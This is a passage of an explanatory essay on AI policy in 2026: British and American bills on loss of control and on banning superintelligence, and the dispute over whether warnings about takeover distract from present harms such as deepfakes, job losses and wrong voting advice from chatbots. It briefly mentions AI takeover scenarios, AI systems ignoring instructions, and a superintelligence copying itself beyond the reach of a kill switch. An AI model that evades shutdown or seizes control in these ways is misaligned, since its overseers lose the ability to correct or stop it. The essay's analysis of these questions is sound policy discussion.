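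In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) drew a different conclusion from the same incidents, saying that existing good security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. He announced £115 million for biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and pointed to existing spending on cyber defence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government said Sobel's ban was not the right approach, although more than 70 members of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support it.

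Loss of control entered British legislation through cybersecurity. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from loss of control. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents a week later. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that the amendment would give ministers broad powers to inspect developers anywhere in the world and make them test their models, while leaving Parliament hardly any time to examine it. Smith also worries about access to new models, citing research that companies already delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with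 the United States.

So far, measures that also address hacking or weapons have done much better than those that depend on the takeover scenario.

| Measure | Main technique | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Damage figures, published frameworks, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, with faster reporting | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open |
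| Illinois SB 315 | The same, with independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Duty to assess loss of control | In use since 2025; voluntary, but tied to a binding law |
| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Computing threshold and compulsory testing | Not passed |
| S. 4214 (data centres) | Halt to construction | Not passed |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban, pause and new department | Not passed |
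| Sobel's bill | Ban, with limits on precursors | Government opposed; second reading scheduled for 13 November 2026 |
| UK cyber bill amendment | Powers over AI used in essential services | Tabled by the government in October 2026 |

The three federal American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Sobel's bill is also unlikely to pass. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual members rarely become law in Britain because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

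## Whether speculative risks draw attention from present harms

Some critics object that talk of takeover draws money, laws and public concern away from harms that AI already causes. A parliament that spends time on banning superintelligence has less time for deepfakes, biased hiring software or data centres. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes and criticises, urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

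Critics raised the objection again in September 2026, after Hubinger's post. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls doomsaying "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. Lennard finds it suspicious that company leaders issued their warnings just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Richard Seymour argues in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment.

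Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objects on moral grounds to focusing on speculative risks. In an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that AI already threatens low-wage workers, disabled people and others with little power. She argues that waiting until AI also threatens the most privileged person in the world implies that the harm to everyone else doesn't matter until then.

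Others think that concern about AI draws attention from older dangers. Harford mentions nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks why people who fear that AI will help someone design a deadly virus worry about AI rather than about weak public health institutions, since strong ones would be needed against such a virus whoever designed it. This is a good question about terrorists who use AI, but it has less force against the takeover scenario, because a hostile superintelligence could choose a weapon that nobody had prepared for.

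In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the objection that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into testable claims. These are that such talk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They ask whether each effect exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it takes attention from present harms. They conclude that the objection is largely unsupported. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so critics may want to check the evidence themselves.

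### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim about public concern. The experiments involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group saw five news headlines about AI as an existential threat, a second saw five about its immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

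Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
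|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Only the impact rating in the second study fell, and the drop narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in the third study, which was larger. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

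These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about competition for attention, because participants can rate two dangers as equally serious without having to choose between them, as a newspaper must when it picks its lead story. Five headlines are also far less exposure than months of news coverage. Hoes said in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' priorities.

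Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that warning of extinction is a poor way to get people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public more involved in AI policy, argue that such warnings have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Hubinger's post had over 37 million views when Marcus (2026) reproduced it in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but a week of alarm doesn't show that people will stay mobilised.

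### Money and laws

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, estimates that people who warn of AI doom have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars. Their fundraising drew money away from work on AI's present harms only if the donors would otherwise have funded that work, and many of them might have funded efforts against pandemics or malaria instead.

There is no sign that groups working on present harms lost their funding, as some critics feared, when human extinction from AI became a popular topic in 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a grant worth about $110,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the foundation gave the group a new grant worth about $440,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised over $200 million for work on present harms. These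 groups might have received even more if nobody had talked about extinction.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that policymakers and researchers should focus their limited resources on urgent harms first. It assumes that dangerous systems are a long way off, and says there is "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents are close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary technician. That assumption has become much harder to defend. In the month the paper was published, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the best models now build their own tools to break into well-protected networks. Present harms may still deserve priority for other reasons.

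Swoboda and colleagues point out that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024, the same year he vetoed SB 1047. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risks, although President Trump later revoked it. In autumn 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks, and two weeks later he signed a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Congress has passed a law against sexual deepfakes but has not passed one restricting superintelligence.

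The British summit on AI safety in November 2023 fits the objection better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with topics related to existential risk, and only one with subjects such as democracy and fairness. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to those other harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since climate summits also concentrate on global warming rather than local air pollution.

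Counting laws shows that legislators can act on both present harms and speculative risks, but it can't show what they would have done if nobody had mentioned takeover. Politicians can also cite present harms to argue against a law on future ones, as Lofgren did when she opposed SB 1047.

### Who gains from the warnings

Marcus believes some people at AI companies sincerely fear extinction, but argues that a decade of talking about it has made those companies richer and more powerful. Marcus writes that every time someone says AI will kill us all, venture capitalists "toss in billions more".

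Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, while warnings were becoming more common. Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a simpler explanation for both, because it gave investors a product to be excited about and other people a reason to worry.

In September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes their new position as putting safety before growth "even at a cost". Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) explains that investors were concerned because optimism about AI had been the main driver of the stock market's gains over the past year. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the days around the announcement, which one would not expect from a successful sales pitch.

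How much a restriction would hurt these companies depends on its form. A slowdown that all the leading labs joined would save them money on computing and leave them in the lead. Expensive licences could even help them by keeping out smaller rivals. But a ban on superintelligence would take away much of what investors are paying for, and the Sanders–Casar bill would add prison sentences and a "corporate death penalty". Self-interest could explain why a company supports a coordinated slowdown or licensing, but it does not explain well why a company would draw attention to a danger that leads legislators to propose a ban.

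The companies' record on binding rules is mixed. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the statement on extinction in 2023, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year and said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and committed to independent evaluators in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Critics are right that a warning commits a company to little, and that its response to a proposed law is a better test of whether it means what it says.

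Companies can also profit from the argument that speculative risks distract from present harms. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved our full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. At the time, Meta was releasing open models, which laws on catastrophic risk might have restricted. Meta also donates to Brookings, which discloses this and says that donations don't influence its findings. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, opposes a slowdown and wants developers to "run as fast as you can". Financial motives are as much a reason to distrust reassurances about AI as to distrust warnings, but they don't help anyone estimate the risk.

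The dispute doesn't divide neatly along political lines either. Two days before the socialist magazine Jacobin published Seymour's essay, The Nation, another left-wing magazine, published the opposite view. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) told readers to fear the technology and regulate it aggressively.

### Measured harms and disputed causes

People can count present harms, unlike speculative ones. Shendruk cites the AI Incident Database, which has collected over 1,600 reports of harm or near harm. In one, scammers used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. But people submit the reports by hand, usually about events that are already public. The monthly count is rising, which might mean that AI is becoming more harmful, that more people are using it or that more people are reporting incidents.

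Even good data can leave open how much AI is reducing employment. In August 2026, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper's title nonetheless begins "No Widespread Displacement". In October, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

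These findings don't strictly contradict each other, since they concern different countries and measure different things. A company can hire fewer young people without shrinking if fewer of its employees leave. But a minister who wants to know whether AI is reducing employment among young people won't get a clear answer. Researchers can count the jobs that exist, but they have to estimate how many there would have been without AI. People estimating the risk of takeover have a similar but far worse problem with their baseline, because economists can at least compare occupations and countries.

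Voting advice is easier to check because election offices publish the correct answers. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reported similar results on the public website.

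A regulator could act on these error rates without settling any dispute about the future of AI, but it still wouldn't know how many people failed to vote because of a wrong answer.

### A catastrophe made of smaller harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that present harms and existential risk may not be separate subjects. It distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, which is a sudden, large event such as a superintelligence seizing power, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

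Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals can break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. People could survive any one of these problems alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust the news or their government resist attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The result is an existential catastrophe in which no AI system takes power.

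Small harms might matter more in combination. Suppose a society faces five kinds of crisis and can cope with two at once but not three. If each crisis is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, three or more coincide 0.9% of the time. If AI raises each figure to 20%, three or more coincide 5.8% of the time. That is almost seven times as often, even without one crisis causing another.

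Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic showed how fast a crisis can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent. The world economy was growing again in 2021, and international connections also helped countries to develop and share vaccines. Accumulative collapse is therefore a speculative risk too. Researchers can measure some of its possible causes today, but not how likely they are to combine into an irreversible collapse.

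If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who cares only about human survival still has a reason to support laws on surveillance and disinformation. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other risks. But Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications, and a wrong answer about a polling date matters even if it never contributes to a collapse. Caring about present harms only because they could help end civilisation would invite Whittaker's objection again. Reducing present harms also wouldn't stop a hostile superintelligence. Kasirzadeh therefore wants both central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share data, as financial regulators do.

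### Shared rules and forced choices

Incident reporting can help address both present harms and speculative risks if lawmakers define incidents broadly. California requires reports only of critical safety incidents, which would not normally include a chatbot that gives the wrong voting deadline or software that rejects qualified job applicants. Requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents would help the affected voters and applicants and give researchers more data on how often AI systems ignore instructions.

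An outside auditor with access to a model can test it for both racial bias and deception, but has limited time and must choose how much to spend on each. Swoboda and colleagues mention a similar trade-off in training data, where removing biased material may reduce discrimination but do nothing about existential risk.

Present harms and speculative risks compete less for attention when it comes to security. Protecting a developer's computers from intruders keeps customers' data private and makes it harder to steal a dangerous model. Properly isolating hacking tests would have protected Hugging Face this summer, whatever the risk from superintelligence. A House bill by Ted Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to shut down or suspend their models, according to TheWrap. That ability would help if a chatbot were encouraging suicide or an agent were attacking a website,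 but it would be much less useful against a superintelligence that had copied itself elsewhere.

A ban on superintelligence would do little about deepfakes or wrong voting advice, which come from models people already have. People concerned mainly with present harms therefore have little reason to put political effort into such a ban, while better audits are unlikely to satisfy anyone who shares MIRI's estimate. According to TheWrap, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the Sanders–Casar bill a "profound mistake" that would sacrifice American innovation and competitiveness.

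Even people who worry about present harms disagree about whether to limit open models. Small companies can build on these models, independent researchers can examine them for bias, and users depend less on a few large developers. But people can also remove the safeguards and use the models to produce sexual deepfakes or attack computer networks. A government can't postpone this choice without consequences, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.
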